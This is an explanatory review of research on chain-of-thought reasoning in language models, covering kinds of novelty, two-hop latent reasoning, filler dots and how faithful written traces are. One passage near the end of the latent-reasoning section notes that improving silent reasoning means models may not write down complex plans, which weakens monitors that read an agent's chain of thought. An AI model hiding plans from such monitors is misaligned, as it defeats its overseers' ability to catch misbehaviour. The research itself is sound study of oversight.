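# Chain-of-thought reasoning with novel symbols, rules and propositions in language models

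## What would count as reasoning with something new?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question. Some of those steps are statements that appear nowhere in the model's training text, because the question concerns an invented word, an unfamiliar rule or a previously unsolved problem. Some researchers think the model produces such statements by applying rules to new material, while others think it retrieves stored patterns and adapts them to fit. Telling these explanations apart requires specifying exactly what is new about a problem, which is harder than it looks.

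### Tokens, weights and context

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, takes the sequence through the same fixed stack of layers, however hard the question is.

Each pass draws on two stores of information, the weights and the context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. They hold whatever the model has kept from its training data. The context is the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

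Attention is the part of each layer that brings in information from the context. For the current position, the layer computes a list of *d* numbers, the query *q*, and for each position *j* up to that point it computes a key *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value *v<sub>j</sub>*. It then sums the values, weighting each in proportion to exp(*q·k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*), so positions whose keys better match the query contribute more. The same operation applies to the user's words and the model's own earlier words, which is why writing something down can help.

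*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much writing out the steps can help. Given eight worked examples with steps before each question, Google's PaLM model solved 57% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, up from 18% with examples that gave only answers. Examples with a row of dots in place of the steps, or with the steps after the answer, did not do much better than examples without steps.

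A reasoning model writes a chain of thought without needing examples. The first was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains, a checker marks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make chains like those that led to correct answers more likely.

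### Zib and wog

Suppose a prompt defines two operations. "Zib" swaps the first and last letters of a word, and "wog" doubles the first letter. The task is to apply zib, then wog, then zib to "pal". A correct chain has three lines:

1. Zib turns "pal" into "lap".
2. Wog turns "lap" into "llap".
3. Zib turns "llap" into "plal".

The first two lines are intermediate propositions because the question does not contain them and neither is the final answer. The first may not be new, since "lap" is a common word and lists of words that spell another word backwards probably pair it with "pal". The second is more likely to be new, since it is hard to imagine a training document about what wog does to "lap".

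To write "llap", the model needs the current string, "lap", and the rule for wog. Attention can fetch the string from the line the model has just written and the rule from the prompt, and later layers can combine them. Once the model has written "llap", the third step can fetch it in the same way, along with the definition of zib. The model therefore never has to carry "lap" and "llap" unwritten through a single forward pass. This account assumes that the model really applies the rules, which the three lines alone cannot prove.

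A wrong answer of "ppal" would suggest that the model had dropped both zibs out of habit, since two zibs in a row cancel. Other mistakes would be harder to interpret. The model probably receives "pal" as a single token rather than as separate letters, so it may fail at zib because it spells badly.

### Four kinds of novelty

Swapping the first and last characters of a string is a common beginner programming exercise. Any large model has very likely trained on many solutions to it, so "zib" is **a new name for a known operation**. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) isolated this kind of novelty using the logical operator XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They gave XOR's truth table the invented name ZENT, printed the table in the prompt and tested five models on chains of the operation. With five operations in the chain, no model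 did significantly worse on ZENT than on XOR, though fifty problems per condition are too few to reliably detect a gap of a few points.

**A new combination** joins known operations in a way that training did not. For example, a model that has practised zib and wog separately may now have to apply one after the other. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines compositional generalisation as systematically recombining learned elements to handle new inputs correctly. Experimenters test it by withholding combinations from training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) counts a problem as new if its combination of string functions is missing from every stage of training, even if each function appeared elsewhere.

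**A longer chain** repeats familiar steps more times than any training example did. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a model that trained on problems of at most four steps and was then given problems of up to eleven. Length is easy to confuse with combination. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) separates the two by holding sequence length fixed when it tests for combination. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) comes close to testing length alone, because its initial model practises all 441 ordered pairs of 21 string functions, so a chain of four contains no unfamiliar pair of neighbours.

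**A new operation** is the hardest kind to find. Rao and colleagues also tested four operators they call novel, but these are less familiar rather than new, since logicians long ago named all sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. On chains of eight and nine operations, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got about 66% right with the less familiar operators and 94% with the standard ones, while its score on ZENT stayed above 90%. The unfamiliar logic therefore hurt this model's accuracy much more than the new name did.

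Whether an operation counts as new also depends on how finely it is divided into steps. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) considers a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition. The model has seen no examples of 7 × 26, but it can write 7 × 6 = 42, 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140 and 140 + 42 = 182. The calculation as a whole is a new operation for the model, but it can also be described as a new combination of old ones. There is no sharp line between the two, because any rule that an English prompt can state is built from words with known meanings. People on either side of the dispute can therefore describe the same result in a way that supports their view.

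This is why "out of distribution" means nothing until one names the respect. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that distance from the training data governs whether a chain of thought succeeds. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*R*<sub>test</sub> ≤ *R̂*<sub>train</sub> + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ)/2*n*)

Here *R*<sub>test</sub> is the expected loss on test problems, *R̂*<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance, the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of problems. Δ equals 1 whenever the test problems could not have occurred in training, which is always the case when they contain an invented name, a withheld combination or a longer chain. The right-hand side then exceeds *B*,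 so the bound rules out no level of test performance, and it is the same for a trivial renaming as for a wholly new operation.

Their experiments distinguish kinds of novelty more carefully than the bound does. They separate changes of task, length and format, and they use four levels of novelty for task: the same operations as in training, a new combination of them, a mixture of seen and unseen operations, and only unseen operations.

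Hupkes and colleagues also distinguish between changing the inputs and changing the correct answers. A prompt that redefines "reverse" as "double the first letter" changes the correct answers, so the answer that training favours is now wrong. An invented word would avoid this conflict because it has no earlier meaning.

### Memorisation, procedures and rules

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can reach a correct answer. Memorisation, in the paper's narrow sense, means reproducing a training sequence almost token for token, and it fails when the wording changes much. Comprehension relies on learned associations that survive paraphrase but needs no intermediate steps. Reasoning is a search through intermediate states, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. The first two both use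 something stored instead of a derivation, so both are memorisation in the wider sense of the word.

Zib-wog-zib is not reasoning by Nwadike and colleagues' standard, because the prompt fixes the order and number of steps. They grant that a single forward pass can model a fixed sequence of this sort. If the prompt instead asked which series of zibs and wogs turns "pal" into "plal", the task would be a search.

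Their scheme leaves room for a distinction that matters more here, between *retrieval of a learned procedure* and *rule application*. In retrieval, the material is new but the method comes from the weights, as when a model does long multiplication on new numbers. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model trained on 10,000 school problems of one type. It may solve the next one by "muscle memory", whereas a model trained on only three may still have to work out the fourth. In rule application, the method comes from the context. A simple check is to edit the prompt so that wog triples the first letter. A model that applies the rule will now answer "pllal".

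Many experiments with string functions test only whether a model can use functions it has already learned. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* uses prompts that name the functions without defining them, so the model has to supply the definitions from its weights. Rao and colleagues include the truth table in every prompt, so their experiment tests rule application, at least for operators the model does not recognise from the table.

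The wording of a chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is reasoning with something new. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) used a Google model to sort sentences of reasoning into four types: those that recite an example, apply known facts or procedures directly, state a general pattern, or apply a rule from earlier in the chain. These types are a sensible way to describe the text, but a sentence that appears to apply a rule can still come from a stored pattern.

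### What the two hypotheses predict

According to the retrieval hypothesis, a model draws its written steps from training patterns that resemble the prompt, and a chain succeeds when some pattern is close enough. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls this "approximate retrieval". According to the recombination hypothesis, a model learns operations in training that it can separate from the material it learned them on, and writing out steps lets it chain those operations on new material. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, defend a version of this second hypothesis for models trained by reinforcement learning.

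| Change to the problem | Retrieval predicts | Recombination predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same structure | Accuracy falls as names become less familiar, and errors resemble answers to familiar problems | Accuracy holds, perhaps at the cost of a longer chain |
| More steps than in training | Accuracy collapses soon after the training length | Accuracy declines smoothly as small errors add up |
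| A false step in the chain | The answer hardly moves while the text keeps its usual shape | The answer follows the false step, unless the model writes a correction |

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues for retrieval, claiming that performance drops sharply when novel nouns replace the familiar ones in a puzzle. The ZENT result counts against that as a general rule, but the mistakes in the same experiment look like retrieval. DREM is true when its two inputs agree, and on chains of two operations, all 14 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors with DREM matched what AND would have given.

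GPT-4o answered five-operation chains of AND or OR with a single token, but averaged more than 335 tokens for every operator with an invented name. A chain of ANDs is true only if every input is true, which a model can check in one forward pass without intermediate steps, so Rao and colleagues seem too quick to interpret the single token as pure retrieval. Their XOR results are better evidence because XOR depends on the running result. GPT-4o also gave one-token answers to two-operation XOR chains, and only 62% of them were right. Both hypotheses may be true of the same model, depending on whether the prompt looks familiar enough for a short answer.

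A model that applies its rules almost perfectly will still fail on many long chains. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, it finishes *n* steps correctly with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 99% per step, that is about 90% for ten steps and 60% for fifty. A gradual fall in accuracy as chains get longer is therefore not evidence of retrieval, though a sudden drop just beyond the training length would be.

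To introduce a false step, an experimenter could change "llap" to "llop" in the second line and let the model continue. A model that relies on its written steps should then answer "plol". Nwadike and colleagues propose this kind of intervention to test whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. If the answer is still "plal", the model may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and started again from "pal". The experimenter has to read the rest of the chain to find out which. Reading the chain can also reveal failures that neither hypothesis predicts. Rao and colleagues found that in all 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors on seven-operation chains, every written step was correct but the declared answer was wrong.

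### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

All these predictions refer to what a model was trained on, which outsiders do not know for the strongest models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that training data is among the subjects they disclose least about. None adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with the tests it publishes. Open weights do not solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models, but they averaged about 30 points out of 100 on the index.

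Training-data disclosure laws do little to show whether test material is new. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and the European Union has a similar rule. Orr (2026) describes the early disclosures as vague in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. OpenAI's, for example, lists broad categories such as public internet sources and licensed datasets. Even a good summary would not show whether a web page already uses "zib" for a swap of letters. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers assume the test material is new without checking, often because they have no access to the training data.

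If an experimenter draws a string of twelve letters at random, the statement of what wog does to it is almost certainly new, whatever the training data contained. There are 26<sup>12</sup>, or about 95 quadrillion, such strings, thousands of times more than the number of tokens in the largest training sets that developers have described. Random drawing does not work for procedures, because nobody can sample from all the rules people have written about, and using a random string does not show that the procedure applied to it is new. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tries to address this with hand-made problems about simple abstract machines, whose constraints interact in unusual ways, but its case for novelty still rests on the designers' judgement of what is unusual.

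The other approach is to train a model from scratch on data the experimenter controls. Zhao and colleagues did so with models of up to three billion weights. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* uses an artificial grammar of symbol rewrites, so the experimenters know the whole pretraining distribution, can check whether something appeared in it, and can audit every step the model writes. The drawback is that these models are small and their artificial worlds are tiny. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including sceptics, accepted that failures in smaller models may not carry over to the strongest ones.

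## Why can writing a result down let a model combine facts it cannot combine silently?

A two-hop question joins two facts through a middle term that the question does not mention. To say who is married to the performer of "Imagine", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Models that know both facts often fail when they must answer immediately, which requires latent reasoning, or reasoning inside forward passes with no written steps. They do much better when they can write "John Lennon" first. Writing the name gives the model no new knowledge, so the benefit must come from how the model stores and moves what it knows.

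### A middle term that arrives too late

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. Each layer can read what earlier positions in the text held one layer below, so a result that first appears at layer 20 can influence layer 21 and above, but never layer 10. This limits which facts a model can combine silently, because facts seem to be stored in the weights of particular layers. If a model works out "Lennon" at layer 20, but the weights that link Lennon to Ono are at layer 10, the result comes too late to use those weights in that pass. If the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters the next passes at the bottom and goes through every layer, including layer 10.

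In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this sequence in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and, for each model, dropped those it could answer when the song or the word "performer" was missing. To see what a layer had computed, they copied the internal activity encoding "Imagine" at that layer into another prompt, which led the model to describe what the activity represented. The description named the middle term in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, and mostly when the activity came from an early layer. The final answer emerged in later layers, at the last word of the question. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the middle term appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

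They then took questions on which a model knew both facts but failed to combine them, copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the forward pass continue. For 32% to 66% of these failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That count is generous, because a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs of layers and a single success was enough. But a wrong name rarely turns into the right one by chance, so many of these failures probably happen because the model computes a needed term in too late a layer.

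### Invented spouses and cities

Real facts make poor test material because a model may have memorised the link between them. For example, "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing 693 trios, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

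They taught these facts to four finished models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with marriages and birthplaces in separate documents. So that the models could learn to handle combined questions, training also included ones such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" for 450 of the trios, answered both directly and with the reasoning written out. The test used the other 243 trios, whose combined questions the models had never seen.

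All four models recalled the single facts perfectly. They answered the combined questions with good accuracy when they could write out the steps, but were at chance when they could not. Llama and Qwen, whose output probabilities could be checked, gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so they did not favor the right answer even slightly.

Written steps did not help automatically, because Llama had to learn to write the spouse's name before the city. When the researchers removed the written-out examples from its training, it could still recall the single facts but did much worse at combining them in writing.

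The late-arrival explanation does not fully account for these results. If facts are stored in random layers, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by luck, so silent accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training only the lower layers on marriages and only the higher layers on birthplaces, but accuracy stayed at chance. They then added a training signal that pushed layer 10 to represent the spouse. The model learned to do this for the people in its training questions, but not for anyone else.

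One suspected obstacle is that a model learns to use a name as an output in some facts and as an input in others. It learns to produce "Hay" when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to take "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal pattern that makes the model output "Hay" may be useless for looking up facts about Hay. Writing the name solves this problem too, because the output of one pass becomes ordinary input to the next.

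### Learning the same fact twice

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a mismatch of this kind. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up symbols. The training data included every individual fact, but its two-hop questions used only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as the second hop of a training question, but if the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

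This happened because, on single-fact questions, the model's lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only had to turn that answer into a symbol, which a single fixed matrix could do almost perfectly. The upper layers therefore never learned to look the fact up. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the model ran the same layers twice, it generalised to all the kinds of two-hop question they tested. Writing down the middle term has a similar effect.

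A model without such a loop has to store facts twice, and Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tried to measure the cost. The three worked with the research group EleutherAI. Let *f* be a lookup that takes a person and a relation, so that *f*(Bob, mother) is Bob's mother. An ordinary program finds the boss of Bob's mother by using *f* twice:

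*f*(*f*(Bob, mother), boss)

A forward pass cannot go back to *f*, so it needs a second copy in later layers:

*f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(Bob, mother), boss)

With *N* people and *R* relations, one copy of the facts takes about *NR* log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, and two copies take twice that. Memorising the answer to every two-hop question separately takes *NR*<sup>2</sup> log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, one copy takes roughly 170,000 bits, two copies take 340,000, and separate answers take 2.9 million.

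Earlier research had found that transformers can store about two bits of fact per weight, so Johnston and colleagues could estimate how much a model was storing from the size it needed to master a set of questions. They trained small models, of 250,000 to 15 million weights, on data about fictional people. Models that answered silently best fitted the estimate that assumed two stored copies of the facts, while models that wrote out the middle term came close to the estimate for one copy.

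The estimate is rough. Their own models stored only about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts, and a search of the models' internal activity did not find the middle term. Their tests on withheld questions are stronger evidence. Models without a chain of thought answered a new two-hop question only if both of its facts had already appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions. Models with a chain of thought did better, but unevenly. They always answered correctly when the second fact had never been a second hop, but never when the question started with a person who had not come first in a two-hop question before.

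None of Balesni and colleagues' 243 test trios had appeared in a two-hop question, so these findings predict that the models would fail on them. The prediction is less clear for a further experiment, in which only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked for the release year of her favourite language. The model had already learned about Scala in pretraining, its original training on general text.

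Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the combined questions, which was clearly above chance but less than a third of the roughly 65% it would have reached by combining the facts it recalled perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it may have succeeded because pretraining had already used facts about Scala as second hops. Johnston and colleagues' results suggest that Llama should have failed, because the invented facts had never been first hops. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by the result and left it unexplained.

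### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B also had some success with two invented facts in a version of the experiment where each marriage came just before the matching birthplace in the same training document. The model may not have combined the facts, since reading "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" in a row can teach it to link Russ directly to Showing. When the researchers put facts about ten other trios between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the model still gave the right city slightly more probability than a random one.

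Another version used no fine-tuning. The prompt listed the two facts, mixed in random order with those of ten other trios, and Llama again answered some of the questions silently.

A likely explanation is that attention makes facts in a prompt available at every layer, while a fact in the weights is usable only at the layers that store it. One layer can match "Russ" in the question to the sentence about his marriage and fetch "Hay". Any later layer can then match "Hay" to the sentence about her birth and fetch "Showing". The model does not need a second copy of either fact, and the order of the facts matters less.

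Models may not always need written steps to work with new material. In the zib and wog puzzle, the rules are in the prompt, so a capable model might apply two of them silently. Written steps matter most when a model has to recall facts from its weights more than once, or when a chain has more steps than its layers can carry out in one pass.

Combining facts in a prompt is not easy for models, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached only about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Llama 3 8B is the same size, so its success with Russ and Hay probably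 comes more from its training than from its number of layers, though the tasks also differ.

Stronger models do far better. When the prompt repeated the problem and complete lookup tables, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions without a chain of thought.

### Connecting things never seen together

The explanations so far concern the inside of the model, but *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives one based on the training data, which would apply even to a model with unlimited layers. Documents tend to mention closely related things together. An encyclopaedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe Paris's climate. A model can therefore learn both links well and still have seen little text that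 helps it directly answer a question about the climate of France's capital.

Suppose that *A* influences *C* only through *B*. Then

*P*(*C* | *A*) = Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *P*(*C* | *B*) *P*(*B* | *A*)

and a model can estimate both terms on the right from things it has seen together.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that this helps in a simple case. Their variables form a chain, each influencing the next, and the training data only ever shows neighbouring pairs. The training objective rewards matching the data but also pulls slightly towards giving every value the same probability. For two variables that never appear together, nothing opposes this pull, so the best possible model just guesses evenly among the *m* possible values. For neighbours, it learns a mixture of the true probability and an even guess. Going through the intermediate variables gives the estimate

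λ*p* + (1 − λ)/*m*

where *p* is the true probability and λ is between 0 and 1. The squared error is then (1 − λ)<sup>2</sup> times the squared error of a direct guess, so it is always smaller.

Researchers tested the idea on transformers by building networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. They trained a ten-layer model on samples that each showed only one small neighbourhood of a network, and in which 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. When the model had to estimate one variable in such a pair directly from the other, it tended to give the target's overall frequency, as if the other variable were irrelevant. It did much better when it could first generate values for other variables, even though it had to choose those variables itself. The researchers averaged ten of these chains for each estimate, because a single chain is noisy.

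Writing out other variables gave no real advantage when the training samples showed almost the whole network. It also did not help when the neighbourhoods grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the model then had no reliable relationships to chain together.

In this experiment, the model connects two variables it has never seen together, which fits the recombination hypothesis. But the result could also fit the retrieval hypothesis, because every link the model uses is a learned association between familiar variables. The combination is new in the sense used in the previous section, but it involves no new names or rules.

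### More steps than layers

A model with dozens of layers should have enough depth for two hops, but it may not have enough for a long calculation. The depth of a forward pass is fixed, and rearranging the stored facts cannot remove that limit. One example of a long calculation is tracking five cups as they are repeatedly reordered. The state, meaning all the information required for the next step, is the current order of the cups. A person who writes down the new order after each move can keep going indefinitely.

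He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this task, with 60 possible rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result solved every length tested, from 8 moves to 128. Models that answered directly did well on short series, but their accuracy collapsed to chance on longer ones. Those with more layers handled longer series before this happened. The paper also proves that on such tasks no computation of fixed depth can produce a successful model's chain, even approximately. This rules out retrieving a whole finished chain at once, but the model could still retrieve a stored pattern at each step.

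How much a chain adds depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers can compute when the number of written steps grows at different rates with the input length *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that yield to a fixed number of rounds of parallel work |
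| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About *n* | Anything that requires tracking a fixed, finite set of states, such as the order of the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of *n* |

The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The written text serves as the machine's memory.

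These results show what some transformer could do with ideal weights, but not that training would find those weights. They also assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. The claim that writing about *n* steps adds computational power depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Balesni and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much such limits matter in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

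Training data may limit silent reasoning more than the number of layers does. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions silently. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

### How far current models get without writing

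To measure silent reasoning on real facts, researchers have to exclude questions that a model could answer from memory. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* leaves out questions whose first and last terms may have appeared together in training. Its results show that an average score can hide large differences between kinds of fact. The best models combined about 80% of the fact pairs they knew when the middle term was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

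A more recent test links facts through numbers, to make memorised answers unlikely. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Without a chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while GPT-4, a much older model, correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model tested was at or near chance on four hops.

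Gemini's scores were 46% and 18% before the tester added filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after each question. Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning, so there is also a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores. Silent reasoning has improved further since then. GPT-6 Astra is much better at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although it still does badly on some types of question.

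Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and tool use. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought. It measures how long a person would need for the questions that a model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 that is about three minutes, and the figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Another language model estimated some of the human times, so the exact length is uncertain. When models can write without a limit, the length of task they can complete has doubled every few months, which suggests that the gap between silent and written reasoning is widening even as silent reasoning improves.

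If models had to write down any complicated plan, people could oversee them by reading their chains of thought. Balesni and colleagues warn that failures on two-hop questions do not guarantee this. They recommend testing directly whether a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought catches misbehavior.

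## Does the content of the written steps matter to the answer?

If a model builds on what it writes, changing the writing should change the answer. Several experiments have found that the answer often stays the same. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, summed up the evidence in Quanta Magazine by saying that writing a chain of thought improves results, that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it is useless and can be removed. A model may still use the results it writes down, because a chain can be a poor record of a computation and still contain numbers that the computation needs.

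### Dots in place of steps

The most drastic change is to replace the steps with something meaningless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) did this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, using a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and has to tell whether it contains three whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in zero. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

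The experiment used four-layer models with 34 million weights, trained from scratch. On lists of twelve strings, models that answered immediately got about 66% right, which is close to guessing, even with five times as much training. Models that had a row of dots before the answer got 100%.

The dots help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. A layer can add one pair of strings at one dot and another pair at the next. A later layer then checks whether a third string completes one of the pairs. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the model can compute them all in parallel without writing any of them down.

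Dots cannot replace steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just worked out, so it does not carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom. Dots therefore only add parallel computation. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a great many dots, a transformer can only solve problems that take a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, tracking the reordered cups from the previous section is not one of those problems.

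The models also found dots hard to learn. They learned to use them when half of their training examples were written chains that listed the sums of pairs, which can all be computed in parallel. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen. In eight of nine runs, they did not learn to use dots after training on chains whose later steps depended on earlier results.

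Earlier commercial models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler dots, but some larger models now benefit from them without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations to solve without writing out any working. Adding dots raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. When they copied the internal activity at the dots from one problem into another, the answer changed about 35% of the time, so the model was using what it computed there.

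Solving these equations takes several dependent steps, but few enough that the model can sometimes do them all in one forward pass. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same order through the layers as when the model answers immediately. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before where the model wrote it. The dots seem to give the model more room for the calculation it does when answering immediately, while a written chain seems to work differently. Success with dots is therefore weak evidence that the words in an ordinary chain don't affect the answer.

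### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, kept the form of the steps but removed their connection to the problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example gave a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the path. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Its rules are exact, so a program can check every operation in a model's trace.

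A second training set had the same mazes and correct paths, but the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace of an unrelated maze. Each set had 500,000 examples.

| Training examples | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Trace from another maze, then path | 83.3% | 11.7% |

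When the training mazes had randomly placed walls, the gap was much larger, with 89% accuracy for shuffled traces and 56% for correct ones. In a smaller experiment, replacing some of the correct traces with shuffled ones lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of shuffled traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones.

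Reinforcement learning then improved the answers without improving the traces. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

These experiments show that a model can learn to solve mazes without a meaningful trace, but they don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. A shuffled trace never helps to predict the path, so the model learns to get the path from the maze itself, perhaps using the trace only as room for extra computation, as it might use a row of dots. Testing whether a model trained on correct traces relies on them would require altering its trace while it is solving a maze.

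The validity check is also strict, since one illegal operation invalidates a whole trace, even one with thousands of otherwise useful tokens. Despite this, almost 98% of the correct answers in the table's middle row, which covers familiar kinds of maze, came with a valid trace.

### The case against calling it thinking

The same group argues more broadly against treating the chain as a model's thoughts in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call this view wishful and say it has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and may lead researchers into unproductive work. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. They also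 note that a DeepSeek model that mixed English and Chinese in its chains became less accurate when the company retrained it to write readable English.

They suggest thinking of the chain as an addition to the prompt. If *T* is the task and *A* is the added text, the model learns to write an *A* for which

*P*(the model solves *T* given *T* and *A*) > *P*(the model solves *T* given *T* alone)

*A* does not have to make sense to a person, but the inequality does not explain why *A* helps. Adding "John Lennon" to the question about the performer of "Imagine" also satisfies the inequality, and that text helps because of its meaning.

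The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts that some passages may be meaningful but objects to people relying on the text as an explanation. It explicitly leaves aside research on how the tokens help the model, so its position is compatible with a model reading back its own results.

They also argue that when a model writes "aha", this cannot mark a sudden internal change, because the only difference on the next forward pass is one more token in the context. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) present evidence against this from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer at each point in the chain. Realisations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted substantially. However,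 they could not consistently match the timing of individual "aha" moments to individual shifts.

### Steps with little effect

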